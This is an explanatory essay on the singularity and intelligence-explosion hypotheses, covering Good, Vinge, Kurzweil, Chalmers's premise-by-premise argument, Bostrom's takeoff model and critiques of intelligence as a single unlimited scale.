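# The technological singularity, the intelligence explosion and the idea of a single unlimited scale of intelligence

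## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when machines that can improve machines raise intelligence far above the human level, so that human life no longer follows familiar patterns. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this turning point is coming. It rests on a feedback loop in which an AI system that is good enough at designing AI builds a better system, which could then build a still better one. If each generation is more capable than the last and the rise is rapid, the result is an intelligence explosion. This is expected to produce superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in virtually all domains of interest.

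The loop itself is called recursive self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process and the singularity is the end state. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops in which humans still do almost all the work and loops whose gains soon stop. This breadth is useful because it lets someone accept that AI already helps to build AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

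### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing past every finite value. An early use of the word about human history comes from Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who created much of game theory and worked on the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to us. Ulam gave the remark a single sentence and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. The remark concerns technology in general and does not mention machine intelligence. Von Neumann also thought about machines that build machines, though Ulam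 did not connect this idea to the singularity. In a text that Zhang and colleagues quote, von Neumann held that above a certain critical size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and thought that somebody would probably build one within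 the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. He did assume, without arguing for it, that the improvements would not dwindle from one generation of machines to the next.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition that we can no more see through than "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The comparison is more about ignorance than about infinite growth, since people today cannot foresee what smarter minds will do, just as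 an outside observer cannot see into a black hole. Vinge complained that this made it hard to write science fiction, because an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead and keep the world intelligible had to include a nuclear war in the intervening years.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. One was AI in the usual sense. Alternatively, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might bind people and computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence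 of the singularity. Without it, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He also quoted Good's passage with its closing condition, which later quotations often drop, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If the singularity never came, he wrote, improvement in hardware would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and people would live in a golden age that was also an end of progress.

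The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with a 2005 book and shifted its meaning. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued from a trend across all technology, estimating that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected humans to merge with their machines and so take part in the change. His account also includes Good's loop, as a late stage of an acceleration that began long before AI. The book's website, *The Singularity Is Near*, describes nonbiological intelligence redesigning itself in an ever faster cycle.

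Academic philosophers came late to the subject. David Chalmers wrote the main early treatment, and *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) presents the first of two journal issues of replies to it. By the time Ord wrote in 2026, a small version of the self-improvement loop already existed. AI systems had found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve AI systems.

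### Three senses and three schools

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes loose, core and strict senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any situation in which accelerating technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, and von Neumann's remark fits this sense. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In the strict sense, which is close to the mathematical one, speed and intelligence both go to infinity within a finite time.

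Hardly anyone defends the strict sense as a forecast, so an objection to infinite intelligence does not refute the core sense. Chalmers points out that finite energy alone would rule out the strict sense, and argues only that speed and intelligence might reach physical limits, which are probably far above the human brain. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would look almost vertical to unenhanced humans and yet be "still finite". Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity in their models will really reach infinity.

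In a September 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the same authors into three schools by their arguments. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which people can use to predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.

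The event-horizon school, associated with Vinge, has as its core claim that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example doesn't fully support the strong claim, since a weak player who can't guess the moves can still predict who will win.

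Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

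Yudkowsky drew up the list to show that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to predict the world of 2099 while also expecting smarter-than-human AI well before then. Making any prediction for that date contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. Extending the old curve also conflicts with the strong explosion claim, under which progress should leave that curve once machines do the research. Evidence for a smooth trend is therefore not direct evidence for an explosion, and in the strong versions it counts slightly against one.

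The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" distinguish intelligence explosions only by speed. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, a hard takeoff reaches its limits very quickly, and a soft takeoff does so more slowly.

### Faster machines, more machines, better machines

Good wrote about machines that design better machines. Two neighbouring ideas often pass under the same name.

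One is the speed explosion, in which machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines of human ability take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year, the two years' worth after that takes six months, and so on. Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

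The other is growth in the number of AI workers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". Chalmers credits *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) with the speed explosion, but the paper has equations that track the size of the research community. Solomonoff reasoned that training the first very capable machine is expensive but training the second costs very little, because its builders can copy the memory across. He thought ten years might be enough to make ten thousand copies of a machine with human problem-solving ability, which would have about the capacity of the whole computer science community. With the community doubled, the cost of computing would halve every two years instead of every four. Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for a rapid rise in the total amount of AI work as each chip supports more of it, and says that several recent economic models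 of an "intelligence explosion" actually describe a labour explosion.

Each of the three could in principle happen alone. A fixed number of machines could run faster without any change in design. Cheaper hardware could allow more copies of a system that run no faster and reason no better than the original. Successive systems could also become more intelligent, solving problems that earlier ones could not solve in any amount of time, even if each took as long to build as the last and their numbers and clock speed stayed the same. In practice, however, one would expect each kind of growth to contribute to the others. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of their own working time to produce successors twice as fast and ten per cent more intelligent. If that could go on for ever, infinitely many generations would fit into four calendar years. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that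 a single machine with many times the capacity of a human should outproduce the same capacity spread over separate researchers, since its parts can communicate in full detail. On that view, adding hardware to one machine could improve its thinking.

Researchers also classify intelligence explosions by what has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* first describes a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. The second type also needs better chip technology, and the third, "full-stack" type needs more chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. It also requires the strongest assumption of the three, that progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

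### The shapes of growth

Suppose that some ability stands at 1 today. Under linear growth it gains the same amount every year and runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Under exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor every year and runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Kurzweil's illustration is a lake on which lily pads double every few days. Pads that cover 1/128 of the water, less than one per cent, need only seven more doublings to cover all of it. Under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, the ability reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and it passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year. Logistic, or levelling-off, growth starts like exponential growth and then slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the ability runs roughly 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39,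 56, 72, 84 and then approaches 100 in ever smaller steps.

The early stretches of these curves are hard to tell apart, and people often say "exponential" when they mean only "fast". An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, so it has no point where growth turns explosive. The "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil describes as such a point moves when one rescales the vertical axis. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date built into it. Ord treats that date as a sign that the model must fail before then, much as Solomonoff did with his "infinity point", but allows that the curve may still describe a large part of the rise. An intelligence explosion could follow a very steep curve for a time and then level off, and it would still be an explosion in Good's sense if it levelled off far above human intelligence.

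### Three claims under one word

Kurzweil's trend lines and Good's loop are evidence for different things, and talk of "ever greater intelligence" easily brings in a further idea, that there is one thing for machines to have more of. Chalmers adopts a single measure of intelligence as a simplifying assumption, and his appeal to physical limits tells against an endless one. Three claims need separate support:

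- Technology, AI included, is advancing fast.
- AI will improve itself explosively, and so will rapidly reach intelligence far beyond the human level.
- Intelligence is one quantity on which all minds can be ranked and measured (the single-scale claim), and that quantity has no upper limit (the unlimited-scale claim).

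## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine into an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The conclusion depends most on the last step, from machines somewhat better than us to machines far better than us, which is also the step most open to doubt.

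### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers works with three levels of machine. In his argument "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, and he sets it very high: an AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

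- Equivalence: before long there will be AI.
- Extension: once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- Amplification: once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half.

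Such long time frames make the premises easier to accept. The economist Robin Hanson complained that they also make the conclusion too weak to matter, because IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade anyway and culture keeps adding to what people can do. Chalmers answered in 2012 that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of AI++. Some recent defenders expect something quicker and more modest. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be momentous, but it wouldn't require a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

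Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban or a general lack of interest. He doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity, since the conclusion would then be close to trivial. A ceiling on machine intelligence near the human level, for example, is not a defeater, because it would make a premise false. Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources such as energy could be classified either way, as a defeater or as a reason to reject a premise.

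He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue. AI+ systems might decide that building successors is not in their interest. He is less sure that governments would stop the process. In a discussion at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff thought the United States would not impose a ban, because that would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

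### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. Within centuries, people should be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior, and a system that behaved that way would be AI.

Many of the classic objections to machine intelligence do little to weaken the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but if so, engineers could try to build machines that use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a perfect simulation of a brain might still understand nothing. But Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of the argument, and a machine with superintelligent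 outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system at all. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a form that would make the brain non-mechanical.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem that weakens this argument. Evolving intelligence might take extraordinary luck, and any beings able to consider the question would still live on a planet where it had happened. In 2012 Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give evolution a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation.

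The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

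These two arguments leave a gap, because the argument for equivalence relies mainly on emulation, which is not clearly extendible. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the brain. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would still be a great help in finding an extendible method. Researchers could run them on faster hardware, modify them and learn from them how thinking works. This seems reasonable, particularly since the extension premise needs only a small step. Anyone who denies that premise must hold that humans happen to be at or near a limit of possible intelligence, or that our ability to build intelligent systems stops at exactly our own level.

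### The amplification step

The amplification premise requires many steps in a row, and Chalmers supports it with an induction. The first AI+ is AI(1), and its creator, which may be a team of humans, is AI(0). The amount by which AI(1) is more intelligent than AI(0) is δ. If every AI(n) will, absent defeaters, build an AI(n+1) that is more intelligent by at least δ, then AI(1) builds AI(2), AI(2) builds AI(3), and the sequence never stops. If enough steps of size δ add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++, the sequence will reach AI++.

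The doubtful part is the supposition that every machine can build one better by δ. It rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI(0) designed AI(1). If AI(1) is ten per cent more intelligent and proportionately better at design, it should be able to design something ten per cent better than anything AI(0) could have designed. The same reasoning then applies to that new machine, AI(2).

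Much depends on whether the gains are sustained. The table sets the intelligence of AI(0) at 1 and shows three possible sequences, each starting with a gain of ten per cent.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | Gain halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
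| 20 | 6.73 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

If the gain stays at ten per cent, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain halves each time, intelligence levels off near 1.21 times the start. If the gain is ten per cent divided by the generation's number, as in the middle column, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes roughly sixty billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the starting level, which is too slow for an explosion. The quick result also requires δ to be a percentage of the previous machine's intelligence. If each machine instead added a tenth of the original level, reaching a hundred times that level would take 990 generations.

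None of this establishes how long a generation lasts. Forty-nine generations take 98 years if each lasts two years, but about four years if each lasts a month. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. He is right about the arithmetic, as the halving column shows. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, since each machine must exceed its maker by at least δ, and δ does not shrink. This keeps the argument valid, but only by building the fixed step into the definitions. Whether real machines would keep taking steps of that size is an empirical question, and as Chalmers says, a critic can still raise it by questioning the premise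 that each machine will build the next.

McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that one method is unlikely to lead all the way from AI to AI++, but he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods as they go. The process could then jump to a very different design when the current one can no longer be improved gradually. This reply is fair if the machines do get more intelligent at each step, which depends on proportionality.

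Chalmers supports the thesis by suggesting that a ten per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than ten per cent. His example is Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than an average person but helped to give the world the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

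The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If we replace every score with its logarithm, steady gains of ten per cent become equal additions, each a smaller percentage gain than the last. Chalmers concedes this and asks only for a measure that fits our intuitions, though he also has a version of the argument that needs no measure of intelligence.

Chalmers's argument doesn't need proportionality to hold forever or for every kind of machine, because 49 generations within one suitable class of systems would be enough. If the gains in intelligence shrink, speed might make up some of the difference. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and he thinks it would be very close to AI++ even if its reasoning were little better than ours. He still regards proportionality as the key issue, and says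 the success of the whole argument may depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

### How hard is the next improvement?

Proportionality runs together how good the designer is and how hard the job has become. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, separates them:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

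Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, but it does show that intelligence can rise quickly either because effort grows quickly or because improvement gets easier.

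Improvement often gets harder because people make the easy changes first. Bostrom accepts this for most ways of making humans cleverer, such as better diet and schooling. But progress need not keep getting harder in every case. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, starts easily with the corners and edges, becomes difficult in the middle, and gets easy again when few pieces are left.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. If one missing insight long delays human-level software, there may already be enough hardware to run vast numbers of fast copies once programmers find it. A system that has just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. With brain emulation, the hard part is scanning the first brain, and the work after that is mostly software. He also borrows Yudkowsky's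 point that the village idiot and Einstein may be almost neighbours on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though we think of them as far apart. A machine that reaches the village idiot's level might therefore soon pass Einstein's.

Several of these gains are available only once. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, asks why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Later practice supports this doubt. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public web from the beginning, so reading it would not be a new gain for a model that reaches human ability. Hardware may be similar, since a well-funded project would probably not leave cheap and useful computing power unused until then.

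Bostrom's case therefore depends heavily on the growth of optimization power. Early on, people supply nearly all of it, and they will probably supply more as a system begins to look promising. The system later reaches what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, any gain in capability also increases the effort going into the next gain.

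The crossover may be a long way off even for a tool that its makers use every day. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine ten per cent faster and its employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time. Google's next improvement then arrives slightly sooner, but the feedback loop is so weak that hardly anyone would notice it.

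Bostrom's best-known model shows what might happen past the crossover. Before it, outsiders apply a constant effort, c, and the system's capability, I, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, in proportion to 1/I. The rate of change is then c divided by 1/I, or cI, which is exponential growth. Bostrom assumes that the system's own effort equals its capability, so at the crossover, where I equals c, total effort doubles to c + I, and the rate of change becomes:

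dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Solving the equation shows that the system's capability reaches x times its crossover level 18 × log₂(2x / (x + 1)) months after the crossover. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months (Bostrom gives 17.9). As x grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and its logarithm approaches 1, so capability reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover.

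Bostrom offers this as an illustration and says that physical limits would intervene before then. The infinity comes from combining two assumptions, that the system's effort grows with its capability and that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, keeps falling. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, it cancels out the growing effort, and the system improves by the same amount every month. The feedback loop is present in all three cases. Bostrom thinks a takeoff lasting between minutes and years is more likely than one lasting decades, but he grants that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve well, and he does not rule out the slow case.

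### What past returns suggest

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large a return a system gets when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, and whether it can keep reinvesting that return. He calls this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

He introduces it by describing the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The important number was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

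k is a handy way to sort opinions, though Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence. Loosely, k is the ratio of each gain to the one before, so it is one half where Chalmers's gains halve and exactly 1 where they hold steady. If k is well below 1 for machine intelligence, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth much as the world economy has grown so far, a view he roughly attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above 1 and the returns to come quickly, because an AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

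Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. If each improvement in the brain were much harder than the last, one would expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken, say, ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Natural selection made these improvements by blind trial and error. An intelligent designer whose skill grew with each improvement should do better, and Yudkowsky thinks it would either get stuck early or start improving very fast, with outcomes in between unlikely.

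This is better evidence than a single example from the early days of computing, but it comes from one lineage, and we could hardly have observed a lineage in which intelligence failed to evolve. Selection for intelligence was probably also getting stronger over the period, which could hide some diminishing returns. And a change that is easy for evolution may be hard for an engineer, or the other way round. Yudkowsky raises all these problems himself and argues that his conclusion still holds.

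The record from computing is mixed too. Exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. Better software raised them much more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using roughly a fifth of the computing power. Chips have improved exponentially, but Yudkowsky notes that the chipmaker Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into them. This makes it hard to base Bostrom's model on the historical trend, because he assumes that roughly constant effort produces the 18-month doubling. If effort was growing, recalcitrance did not fall as fast as his model requires.

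Yudkowsky's more distinctive argument is that an AI could use its advances to improve its own mind, which people have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger brain, faster neurons or better neural circuitry, so every generation of inventors started with much the same brain. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to grow much faster than humanity's have. This is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from human history, but it doesn't show how much easier or harder each improvement to the AI's mind would be.

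### Why there is no teaching explosion

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning might also apply to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would leave present-day education far behind. This argument follows Good's wording almost clause by clause. Few people would expect a teaching explosion, so Good's wording alone can't establish an intelligence explosion.

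Chalmers suggests that the teaching version may fail at two points, both of which correspond to premises of his own argument. First, it's far from clear that we can train a superteacher, because ordinary teacher training is not obviously an extendible method. Second, proportionality is doubtful, because a teacher who is ten per cent better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are ten per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains will eventually bring diminishing returns.

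Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment helps to explain why AI design might be different from teaching. A teacher can change what pupils know and how they approach a problem, but has to work with the brains they have. An AI developer can change a system's size, speed and basic algorithms. Teachers also have to start again with every pupil, and turning a child into an expert takes decades, whereas a developer can copy a finished system at once.

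These differences are real, and they remove the most obvious reason why better teachers don't lead to an explosion. But AI research might have its own counterpart to the pupil's brain, something that every generation of machines has to work with and none can improve very much, such as the supply of chips or the time it takes to run an experiment. That would limit better designers much as the brain limits better teachers.

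## The claim that intelligence is a single scale with no upper limit

Each step in Chalmers's argument is a ten per cent gain in intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Any graph of an intelligence explosion needs the same assumption. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that such a graph can show intelligence growing exponentially only if its vertical axis puts minds in order. They reject this ordering, which many other authors take for granted, because they think intelligence has too many dimensions to fit on one line.

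### Four claims in one picture

Yudkowsky often drew intelligence as a line when he lectured on the intelligence explosion. In the everyday version, the village idiot is at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky considers this parochial, and in *My Childhood Role Model* he replaces it with a line on which a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end and the line continues far to the right. Bostrom's 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, contrasts much the same two pictures. In his version, AI starts at zero intelligence and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse.

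The picture combines four claims:

1. We can rank any two minds by intelligence.
2. The distances between ranks mean something, so there is a fact about whether the village idiot is closer to Einstein or to a chimp.
3. One underlying ability drives performance across very different tasks.
4. The line has no right-hand end.

The first two make up the single-scale claim, and the fourth is the unlimited-scale claim. The third is a common reason for believing the first two, though they could be true without it.

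A scale can rank things without having meaningful distances between the ranks, measuring a single quantity or extending without limit. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, but the distances between its numbers mean very little. Diamond is several times harder than corundum, at 9. A decathlon gives every athlete one score, although the shot put and the 1,500 metres require very different abilities. Speed is a single quantity with meaningful distances, but nothing can go faster than light.

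Few authors assert all four claims. Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely on the first two, at least roughly. When Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the most advanced AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric", he needed only a gap wide enough that the choice of metric didn't matter. Psychologists who defend a general factor of intelligence hold the third claim, but only about people, not minds in general. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that satisfies the first two claims and contradicts the fourth. Chalmers assumes a measure to keep his argument simple, and he expects physical limits. Hardly anyone defends the fourth claim explicitly. Even Yudkowsky, who places planet-sized computers and galactic minds from science fiction on the right of his line, refers to its "extreme right end".

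### Ranks and distances

Ranking minds is difficult even among people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, but the adult knows more and makes fewer mistakes. AI researchers have a similar disagreement. Most benchmarks measure what share of a set of tasks a system can do. François Chollet, whose view Ord describes, thinks intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new capabilities, so a system that reaches the same skill with less data is more intelligent. Two systems could easily rank in opposite orders under these two views. Even people who agree to measure capability must decide how much each capability counts.

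The distances on the scale are also disputed. When Yudkowsky showed his line at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky answers that he means distance in the space of brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, and both are much further from a chimp. That is a fair reason to place the two humans close together in design, but they might still be far apart in achievement, because a small change in design can make a large difference to what someone achieves. Chalmers's example of Turing relies on the same point.

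The spacing matters because people have used it in forecasts. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the argument that if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. But a short distance between two human brains doesn't by itself imply a short wait, because AI developers may not move through the space of brain designs at a steady pace, and their systems may not resemble brains at all. An earlier piece by the same writer, *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), extended the IQ scale to animals for illustration, giving a rat 10, a chimp 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. It warned in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. On those numbers, the village idiot is much closer to a chimp (30 points) than to Einstein (140 points), which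 is the opposite of Yudkowsky's spacing.

Speed at least has natural units. *Superintelligence 5*, another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, observes that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner. It is much less obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

Even when everyone agrees on a ranking, the distances between ranks can be ambiguous. Ord explains that Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other, and a difference of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gained 400 points every decade would therefore improve linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord is not sure there is a fact about which scale is the natural one. This weakens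 any argument based on the linear rise in chess ratings, including the argument that progress in chess shows diminishing returns.

### The general factor in human test scores

The best evidence for a single underlying ability comes from psychology. People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern with a general factor of intelligence, now called g. In his theory, a pupil's mark in English or mathematics is the sum of three parts: g, an ability specific to that subject, and random noise. The specific abilities are unrelated, so any correlation between the two marks comes from g.

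Spearman's theory predicted that no correlation between the marks would remain once researchers allowed for g. This was nearly true in his data but false in larger and more varied data. Psychologists responded by adding further factors and keeping g as the largest. That factor typically accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the variance in test scores, and often about a third.

The statistician Shalizi (2007) argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* that these results are much weaker evidence than they look. Psychologists find g by factor analysis, a technique that summarises many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. If all the correlations are positive, the algebra guarantees a leading factor that correlates positively with every test. Shalizi also applies the technique to cars, using measurements such as price, weight, engine size and length. The leading factor is roughly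 the size of the car, which is a useful summary of the measurements but not a hidden cause of both the car's weight and its price.

A large general factor can appear even when the test results have no common cause. Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. Across a thousand runs, a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average, which is more than g often describes. This counts against one possible defence of g, that it is too large to be a by-product of the method.

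The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that correlations between test scores can equally well be explained by tests drawing on overlapping sets of unrelated abilities. His result counters another reply, that correlations in real scores must have a cause and that a common ability is the obvious candidate. Suppose six unrelated abilities, A to F, are equally important. One test uses A, B, C and D, a second uses C, D, E and F, and a third uses A, B, E and F. Each pair of tests shares two of its four abilities, so each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Factor analysis would find one general factor that accounts perfectly for all three correlations and describes half of the variance, even though none of the six abilities is used in all three tests. Shalizi builds a larger model of the same kind with 2,766 independent abilities.

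The psychologist Eric Turkheimer argues in Cato Unbound (2007) that positive correlations among tests are not enough to support g, the general factor of intelligence. The relations among tests would also have to be one-dimensional, and he says they never have been.

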